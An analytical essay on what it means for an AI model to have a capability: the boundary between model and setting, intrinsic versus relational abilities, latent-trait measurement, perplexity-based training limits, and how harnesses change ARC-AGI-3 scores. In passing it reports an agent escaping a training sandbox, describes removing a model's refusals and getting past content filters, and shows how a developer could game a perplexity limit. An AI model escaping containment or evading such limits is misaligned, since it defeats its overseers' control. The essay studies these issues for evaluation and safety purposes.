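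A different problem arises if training works so well that a model never attempts a harmful task, whatever the prompt. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin offer a possible amendment, which requires that some other action be practically available to the model and that trying it would lead to success. They suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. The amendment is reasonable, but it makes ability depend partly on what the model is likely to do, which evaluators usually call propensity.

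### Where the model ends

The phrase "background conditions" implies a boundary between the model and everything else. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, or pieces of text, and scores each token that might come next. Other software has to split the user's text into tokens and use the scores to choose the next one. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the core function, fixed by its architecture and weights, and count the rest as background.

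They defend this boundary with what they call the "fixed point" perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if evaluators keep it the same in every test, and as part of the background if they vary it. Evaluators vary prompts, sampling methods and sometimes even how software divides text, so these belong to the background. Further training changes the weights and therefore produces a new model, although success after a small amount of it is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

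Harding and Sharadin also conclude that especially complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, creates a new model. People do build and test such an arrangement as a unit, but the fixed-point rule depends on what evaluators hold constant, not on complexity. Under that rule, a simple calculator would become part of the model if every evaluator supplied the same one, while an elaborate harness would remain background if evaluators kept swapping it for another. The rule is a convention for comparing results, as Harding and Sharadin largely admit, and someone who steals the weights need not follow it.

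The boundary between a model and its setting matters because the test for trying doesn't exclude tools. If a model passes its sums to a calculator, its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it counts as able to add unless the evaluator treats the model and calculator together as a new model. Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion by reporting both the model and its setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* has one entry for the system's identity, including its version and any fine-tuning, and another for its operational context, including access method, settings, tools and budget.

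### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

AI auditors have approached the same problem by studying risk. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research in November 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. One important cause is the system's affordances, or its means of acting on the world. These depend on how many people use the system, what software it connects to and what guardrails surround it.

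The paper defines three sets of behaviors, which differ in the affordances the system is assumed to have. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position.

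A trained chatbot that is stored but not running on any computer has the absolute capability to converse. It lacks the contextual and reachable capabilities to do so until someone loads it. A system such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there and add them. Six-digit addition is then one of its reachable capabilities but not one of its contextual ones.

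Training a large model on stored text may greatly increase its absolute capabilities, even though the model can do almost nothing in the world while it is only predicting text. If a developer then connects the finished system to the internet, its contextual and reachable capabilities increase but its absolute capabilities stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to review decisions that expand a system's affordances, as well as the training of new models.

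The scheme also separates a system's propensities from its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring propensities separately because a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, whereas more capability should only make success more likely. For instance, an investor can lose money by taking too much risk or too little. In experiments with six families of language models, measures of capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either did alone.

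The scheme is less clear about scaffolding. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system as a model plus its built-in prompts, scaffolding prompts and databases, but they also list scaffolding among the affordances. Replacing the scaffolding can change a system's absolute capabilities only if the scaffolding counts as part of the system rather than as an affordance.

Sharkey and colleagues also draw the boundary in a different place from Harding and Sharadin, so the two can disagree about whether a model has a capability even when they agree on the facts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model can't carry out cyberattacks by itself but can when its built-in prompt contains the manual for a hacking tool. They say the system has a dangerous capability that the model lacks. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt as a background condition, so on their view the model itself has the capability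 if it reliably succeeds when it tries.

### How these differ from capacity in the ICF

Absolute capability seems to be the natural counterpart of capacity in the ICF, since both are meant to leave out the incidental features of a particular setting. But capacity is measured in one standard environment, normally without aids, while absolute capability allows any environment and any aid.

| Concept | Setting | What it covers |
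|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability | Any hypothetical affordances | What the system could do |
| Reachable capability | Present affordances and those it could obtain | What the system could do |
| Contextual capability | Present affordances | What the system could do |
| Capacity (ICF) | One standard environment, normally without aids | The highest probable level of functioning |
| Performance (ICF) | The current environment, with its aids and barriers | What the person does |

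The case of Gregory Curry, a boiler repairman whose insurer refused him an artificial leg, shows how much capacity and absolute capability can differ. His capacity to walk without an aid was poor. But if the terms for AI systems applied to him, walking would have been one of his absolute capabilities, because he could presumably have walked with an artificial leg. Walking would have become a reachable capability if he had been able to raise the down payment, and a contextual one once he had the leg.

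Although an assessor can observe a person's capacity in a test room, nobody can observe an AI system with every possible set of affordances. One success can show that a behavior is among a system's absolute capabilities, but no number of failures can show that it isn't, because the system might succeed with the next tool or prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that success depends heavily on the examples in a test and on how someone instructs the system, which makes it hard in practice to be sure that a capability is absent.

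Taken literally, absolute capability may also include too much. If the hypothetical affordances include access to a much stronger AI, a weak model that could forward a question and copy the answer would share many of the stronger model's absolute capabilities. Evaluators therefore need some limit on the tools they consider, such as an attacker's budget. Setting that limit specifies an environment, although one with far more tools than the clinic floor.

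The ICF has no entry for contextual capability, because performance covers only what a person does, not what they could do. An AI agent with access to a company's payment system may never have made a fraudulent payment, but a security officer would still want to know whether it could make one with its current access.

### Three meanings of "a property of the interaction"

People who object to treating capability as a property of the model often say it is a property of the interaction between the model and its setting. This claim can mean at least three things, and a model that breaks into computer networks can illustrate each.

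On the display reading, the ability belongs to the model but shows only in some conditions. If an evaluator sees a model exploit a certain flaw only after connecting it to a command line, then on this reading the model already had the ability, and the connection gave it an opportunity to use it.

On the effect reading, the model has the ability and uses it, but the consequences depend on its setting. The same intrusion may expose a cafeteria menu on one network and shut down an intensive care unit on another. The harm is therefore a property of the model and its setting together. Someone can accept this and still think that the skill is entirely in the weights.

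The relational reading goes further, because it makes the ability itself partly a relation to something outside the model. Suppose a model can break into a particular hospital's network, and the hospital then repairs the flaw the model exploits. The model can no longer break in, although nothing about it has changed. Philosophers who write about human welfare already use "capability" in a similar way. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes Martha Nussbaum's idea of "combined capabilities", which are opportunities that a person's abilities and their political, social and economic environment create together. In this sense, Curry's capabilities increased when his insurer approved the leg.

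A score that rises when an evaluator improves the harness is consistent with all three readings, so evidence that results depend on the setting doesn't show that the ability is relational.

### The key and the lock

Whether an ability can be relational is an old question about dispositions, such as fragility, the tendency of a glass to break when struck. Many philosophers hold that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on the object itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, David Lewis held that duplicates, things with exactly the same intrinsic properties, have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. Two copies of a model's weights are nearly duplicates in this sense.

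The best-known counterexample is a door key. Sydney Shoemaker observed in 1980 that his key could lose its power to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even though the key stayed the same. George Molnar answers that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition when the lock is changed. Jennifer McKitrick thinks this answer fails, and argues that there are many extrinsic dispositions, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon without losing any mass, and a town may become vulnerable when its allies withdraw their troops.

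The encyclopedia entry supports McKitrick's view, but Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) disputes both her definition and her examples. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends the view that whenever a physical object has a disposition, it has it in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic.

A defender of intrinsic abilities can also accept McKitrick's point about words but reply that the intrinsic basis explains what happens. A key opens a door because of the shape of its teeth, and a glass breaks because of its microstructure. Some philosophers have argued that once the microstructure has explained the breaking, fragility explains nothing further. Toby Friend and Samuel Kimpton-Nye draw a related distinction between dispositions, which people can fairly uncontroversially ascribe to objects, and powers, which philosophers posit to explain how those objects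 behave. For an AI model, the weights would be the basis, and "able to break into that hospital" would be a convenient description of what the weights lead to in that setting.

This reply is a good reason to study the weights, which go with the model into every setting. But explaining why a key opens a lock requires describing the lock as well as the key's teeth. Lewis himself discussed dispositions that come in pairs, where two things jointly produce a response, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). The hospital's flaw is as much a part of the explanation for the break-in as the model's skill, and the flaw is the part the hospital can repair.

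Molnar's answer also requires evaluators to describe the environment. An evaluator who says that a model can open "locks of a certain type" has to specify the type, which for a cyberattack may include the flaw, the defenses, the available tools and the time allowed. The environment then appears in the name of the ability instead of in a separate entry. An evaluator who reports "able to exploit this flaw on an undefended machine within ten hours" gives much the same information as one who reports a relational ability and lists its conditions.

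The choice does affect when a result goes out of date. A report that a model can exploit a type of flaw remains true after the hospital repairs its network, but a report that the model can break into that hospital becomes false. A developer deciding whether to release weights that many strangers will use needs the longer-lasting claim, while the hospital needs the one about its own network.

### Which reading each account needs

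Harding and Sharadin need the display reading for their main definition, in which the ability stays constant while the methods of bringing it out change. They apply it to a model behind a perfect content filter. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but the filter "masks" it, much as thick padding around a vase stops people from using their ability to break it. They also say that the model lacks the "deployment-specific" ability while the filter is in place. That ability is relational, as are the abilities of users, which they leave for other work. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone.

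Sharkey and colleagues use all three readings. Absolute capabilities fit the display reading because they stay constant as the system gains affordances. Contextual and reachable capabilities are relational, since an operator can add or remove them without changing the system. Their broader concern is damage to the world, which requires the effect reading.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has access to. This is a purely relational reading, so an agent loses a capability when its operator disconnects a tool that the capability depends on. The definition is enough for a company governing agents it controls, but it is little help in judging what a thief could do with the weights.

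Several technical definitions use the display reading but set different conditions for the display. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average result across a range of queries and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. A skill that appears with one prompt in a thousand would not raise the average much, though an attacker might need only that prompt. Harding and Sharadin's definition is stricter for safety purposes because it counts a capability as present if the model succeeds reliably under even one set of conditions.

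*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which breaks tasks into steps that depend on one another, gives the word "intrinsic" an unexpected meaning. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

A model's capability at one step of a task is its probability of success at that step, given the state of the earlier steps. It is called natural capability when the evaluator leaves the earlier steps to the model, intrinsic capability when the evaluator supplies them correctly, and resilience capability when the evaluator supplies false ones. If a model has to read two values off a chart and then compare them, its intrinsic capability at comparing is its success rate when someone gives it the right values. Like a clinician measuring capacity, the evaluator is trying to isolate one skill, but does so by giving help instead of taking it away.

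Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, questions the assumption behind the display reading, arguing that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors, such as adding numbers. Freiesleben would define an ability such as reasoning by its place in a network of relations to particular tasks and to other abilities, such as memory, without assuming that anything in the weights corresponds to it.

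The doubt is strongest for broad abilities. Many dangerous-capability evaluations test something much narrower, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack on a particular network. An evaluator can report that the model succeeded in six of twenty runs, and under what conditions, without deciding whether it has an inner attribute called hacking skill. The evaluator needs to assume such an attribute only to predict what will happen on a different network.

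## Why measure capability as a property of the model alone?

A developer cannot test a model on every network someone might use it to attack, or with every tool a user might connect. The model is the one thing all these settings share. If evaluators could measure its capability apart from any setting, they could predict something about how it would perform in settings they have not tested.

### An upper bound for settings nobody foresaw

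A developer that sells access to a model does not know what its customers will build with it. Customers also keep changing their products, so a complete list of deployments would soon be out of date.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them in private and train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers that keep their weights secret face a similar risk from theft, because a content filter on the company's servers does not affect a stolen copy running elsewhere. Even when the weights are secure, a user may find a prompt that gets past the filter.

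A model can also do harm before it has any customers, because its developer runs it in training, in tests and often as an assistant to its own researchers. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same month, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was limited because of the model's cybersecurity skills, and that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public for similar reasons. An assessment of public use alone would have missed Mythos, even though someone could have stolen its weights.

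Measuring the model alone would cover all of these cases at once. Suppose evaluators knew the most a model could achieve in any setting an attacker could arrange. If that maximum were below the level at which an attack becomes dangerous, the model would be below that level in every actual setting, including those nobody has thought of. The evaluators wouldn't need to know who the users are or whether the filter works.

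The argument works only when the model's maximum capability is below the dangerous level. If the maximum is above that level, some settings may be dangerous and others harmless, so the developer still has to examine them. An upper bound on ability also covers only harms that require unusual ability, which excludes harms such as a chatbot keeping a lonely man talking until four in the morning.

OpenAI estimated a worst case of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Playing the part of a well-funded attacker, its researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as it could at biology tasks, with a web browser, and at hacking tasks, with a coding environment. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it might have been slightly more capable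 than the open models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

However, the argument needs an upper bound on capability, and this kind of test gives only a lower bound, since another tool or prompt might have done better. Evaluators who treat their best result as the limit are assuming that no attacker will improve on it. That is reasonable for attackers with less money and expertise than OpenAI, at least for some months, but less so over several years, because the published weights stay the same while tools and training methods improve. A developer that relies on a worst-case test therefore needs a margin between the result and the dangerous level, and a wider margin if it plans to publish the weights.

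### Ability as a hidden quantity

An evaluator who wants to describe the model itself has to get from scores on particular tests to something that explains them. Psychologists have long done this for people by treating ability as a latent trait, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that predicts success across many tasks. Item response theory, the standard method, relates ability to success with a formula:

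P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The task's discrimination, a, is how sharply the task separates models with ability above b from models with ability below b. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of success.

Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a program, and the task has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5. For a model with ability 1, the exponent is −1.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, the chance of success is 1/5.48, or 18 percent. A model with ability 3 would succeed 82 percent of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two figures would be 38 and 62 percent, and an evaluator would learn much less from the task about which model was better.

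Evaluators don't know these values at the start, so they run many models on many tasks and choose the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can still receive different ability estimates if they fail on questions that differ in discrimination.

The formula is appealing because it separates θ, which belongs to the model, from a and b, which belong to the task. An evaluator who knows all three can predict how a model will do on a task it has never been tested on. But the formula has no term for the harness, the budget or the prompt. If evaluators use the same harness throughout, its effect is included in the estimates of ability and difficulty, and θ describes the model only as it behaves in that harness. How far θ is a property of the model depends on how much it would change in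 a different harness.

AI evaluators already use the method on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale because new models quickly reach the top of each benchmark, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Evaluators can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two took mostly different tests. According to a web summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used a version of this index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, and combined its internal benchmarks with public ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index's statistical model to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The index is useful for tracking general progress, but a single number doesn't show whether a model is better at hacking or at biology.

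### Rating what a task demands

In ordinary item response theory, difficulty depends on who takes the test. A task looks hard if most of the models in the pool fail it, so a new generation of models can change the estimates for everything else. AI evaluators who borrowed the ICF would have the same problem, because there is no stable population of models to serve as a norm.

Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided this by rating the tasks themselves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the method as starting with a written rubric for each of several general abilities. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability each task demands, and the evaluators compare these ratings with the results of the model being tested. If that model solves nearly every task at level 2 for reasoning, half of those at level 3 and almost none at level 4, its reasoning ability is about 3,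 regardless of how other models did.

The evaluators can then rate the demands of a new task and predict the result before running the model. This would help with tasks that are expensive or too dangerous to run. The ratings also help explain failures, because the evaluators can see which demand was above the model's level.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who build on this work, say it has high predictive power and can anticipate results beyond the original benchmark. That is some of the best evidence that evaluators can learn something about the model itself, because a score that reflected only the quirks of one test would not predict results on another. The evidence is weaker for dangerous capabilities. It is easier to predict a model's answer to another benchmark question than to predict whether an agent with tools will complete a week-long intrusion. Giving the agent a calculator or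 a notebook also changes what the task demands of the model.

### Propensities that can be too strong or too weak

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the method in 2026 from what models can do to what they tend to do. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The 50 percent chance is the best choice because its average payoff is $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1 percent chance. A reckless agent takes the 1 percent chance, and a timid one takes the certain $10. The ordinary formula can't describe both failures because its curve only rises.

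The extended formula therefore has a lower limit, b₁, and an upper limit, b₂:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, here risk aversion. The factor containing b₁ falls toward zero when the agent is too reckless, and the factor containing b₂ falls toward zero when it is too timid. A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. For the gamble, the limits b₁ and b₂ are −3 and 1. An agent at either limit chooses well about half the time, and an agent in the middle, at −1, always does. If b₂ is infinite, meaning that an agent cannot have too much of the propensity, the factor containing b₂ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capability.

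To test the formula, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the acceptable range for each question on a scale from −3 to +3. They studied four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. When they pushed models toward either extreme, they could measure the shift. A propensity estimated on one benchmark also predicted behavior on held-out tasks.

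The experiment supports measuring propensities but shows why they can't supply an upper bound. If researchers can push a model toward recklessness, so can someone who gets hold of it later. Low ability protects against that person better than low propensity does. The four propensities are also common and mostly harmless, whereas a tendency to sabotage work might appear once in thousands of runs, so evaluators would need far more data to place it on a scale.

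### Errors that do not average out

Latent-trait methods assume that whatever pushes a score away from the true ability is random. Jo and Wilson argue that this is a tolerable assumption for people but a false one for current AI systems. They begin with the simplest theory of testing, in which an observed score φ is the true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. A tired student might misread one question and guess another correctly, and over a long test these accidents cancel out. Nearly all AI benchmarks report an average over questions, so they rely on this theory, usually implicitly.

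The mistakes of AI systems are less like accidents. A model's answers can change when someone rewords a question, reformats it or adds a distracting detail. They also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and on the instructions the developer puts before the user's text. Jo and Wilson add a term for each of these:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

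For question i, the wording x shifts the measured success rate by s, the settings h shift it by r, and the context c shifts it by g. Suppose a model's true success rate on a question is 50 percent, and one wording lowers the measured rate by 20 points. An evaluator who runs that wording a thousand times will get a result very close to 30 percent, because repetition reduces the random error but not the shift.

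To make ability measurable at all, Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts due to wording average zero over all the natural ways of asking the same question. A defender of model-level measurement can reply that, if this assumption holds, evaluators can write many versions of each question and average the results. Testing becomes more expensive, but ability (θ) remains a property of the model.

This is a good answer for wording, but it assumes the zero average. Without that assumption, no amount of data could separate the model's ability from the effect of the wording. Benchmarks usually contain one hand-written version of each question, and nobody knows the full range of natural versions from which to draw others. The answer is weaker for tools and developers' instructions, because the natural range of harnesses is hard to define.

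Averaging is also the wrong remedy when the concern is an attacker, who will look for the wording that works best. If three wordings shift a 50 percent success rate by −20, 0 and +20 points, the average is 50 percent, but the attacker can succeed 70 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should therefore search for the most favorable shift, which is what elicitation does. The systematic shifts that bias an estimate of θ don't interfere with this search. But the resulting 70 percent describes the model together with its best-known setting. The upper-bound and latent-trait arguments are both reasons to test "the model", but evaluators who follow them will get different numbers.

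### One number for pacing the industry

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring language models by their perplexity, which leaves out prompts, tools and users. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In later stages, including reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so tracking that intelligence is the key to understanding progress in AI.

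Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If the probability was 0.4, its negative natural logarithm is about 0.92. Averaging this quantity over all N tokens in a text gives the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss:

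log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower result means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the token that came next.

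Log-perplexity is measured on a text that stays the same for every model, much as clinicians test every patient on the same flat floor. OpenAI takes its text from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. They found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

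*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that their post did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

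Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. As the basis for a limit, Kaplan argued, it misses what reinforcement learning adds to a model, and it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these figures from Kaplan's article, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

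| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning.

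These figures are strong evidence against perplexity as the only limit, but not against measuring the model alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so what o3 gained from it is as much a part of the model as what it learned in pretraining. Kaplan's comparison also depends on a capability index, which is an attempt to sum up a model in one number. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about which stage of the model to measure.

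The incentive problem is more serious. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that these unused improvements could leak, or allow a sudden jump once the limit was lifted.

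Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could game a limit. Their example is a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their figures, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model gives a word a probability of 0.25 as a single token, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 per token, although it predicted the whole word no better. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word, look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Developers could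 fix this by testing on a shared text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, ideally with limits on new training methods. They think its gaps make it incomplete rather than harmful, and that developers could amend a first standard later. But they also think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a cap on perplexity would not hold back the development that worries them most.

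Another gap appeared in the opposite direction in 2026, when perplexity improved much faster than before but two broader capability indexes continued on their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. This is a hypothesis, but it fits how perplexity is measured. Perplexity tests one prediction at a time on text that someone else wrote, so it cannot show how much a model gains when an evaluator lets it reason at length before answering.

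## How far do results depend on tools, budget and test setup?

Evaluators can measure perplexity without a harness, but they need one for any test in which a model acts. The choice of harness can change the result a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, using the test's standard harness. It scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article on the year's results (Faisal, 2026).

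### What the adapted harness changed

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal moves. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for first-time players who completed that level. A model scores 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that median. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public ones.

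ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard one gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarizes the history when it grows too long (compaction). By default, ARC Prize gives models neither web search nor the ability to run code. The 30 points therefore came mainly from better memory, not new tools.

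OpenAI had already traced this effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which seemed surprisingly bad at the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

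ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without developers' own settings makes comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It now publishes both scores, explaining that one measures how models compare under the same interface and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. This is sensible, but an identical interface does not handicap all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so they may lose more than others when a harness discards it.

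The dispute resembles the question of whether a clinician should assess walking with or without a cane, but it is harder to settle because it is unclear whether a model's own earlier reasoning counts as an aid. For a person, memory is a body function in the ICF's terms, and no clinician would remove it to create a standard environment. In these tests, however, the model's weights don't change between moves, so other software has to store the reasoning and return it to the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning, but they also require a model to apply what it learned on one level to the next, and the harness limits how much of that learning the model still has.

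### Larger changes to the harness

Other teams went well beyond these two settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a working program. The model checks the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol now has scores on the same public games in three harnesses, including Schema.

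| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Part of Schema's gain came from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game on which Sol scored below 80, and kept the better score. They also report 98.98 percent for Anthropic's models, but that figure does not come from a single model, because the second attempt used a different one.

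In the table, OpenAI's model scored 57 points higher with a harness built elsewhere at about the same time than with OpenAI's own, even though OpenAI knows the model better than outsiders do. OpenAI was demonstrating its ordinary product settings, not searching for the maximum. But anyone who wanted an upper bound, such as a dangerous-capability evaluator, would have badly underestimated what other people could get from the model if they had stopped at those settings.

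Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a similar jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent in the Strands harness. Some of that difference may come from the games used, because ARC Prize measures official scores on unpublished games that outside teams normally cannot use.

A good harness can also make up for modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a coding agent on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and its best entry scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder had also removed parts of the network and stored the rest less precisely to make it fit, and one selected entry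 in each of the competition's two tracks used weights from further training. It is therefore unknown how much the harness alone contributed to the score, and Frieder credits many complementary choices. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it could likewise change both the model and its harness.

### What more reasoning and more money buy

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. This is the clearest experiment on budget because it varies reasoning effort and harness separately.

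| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapted cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

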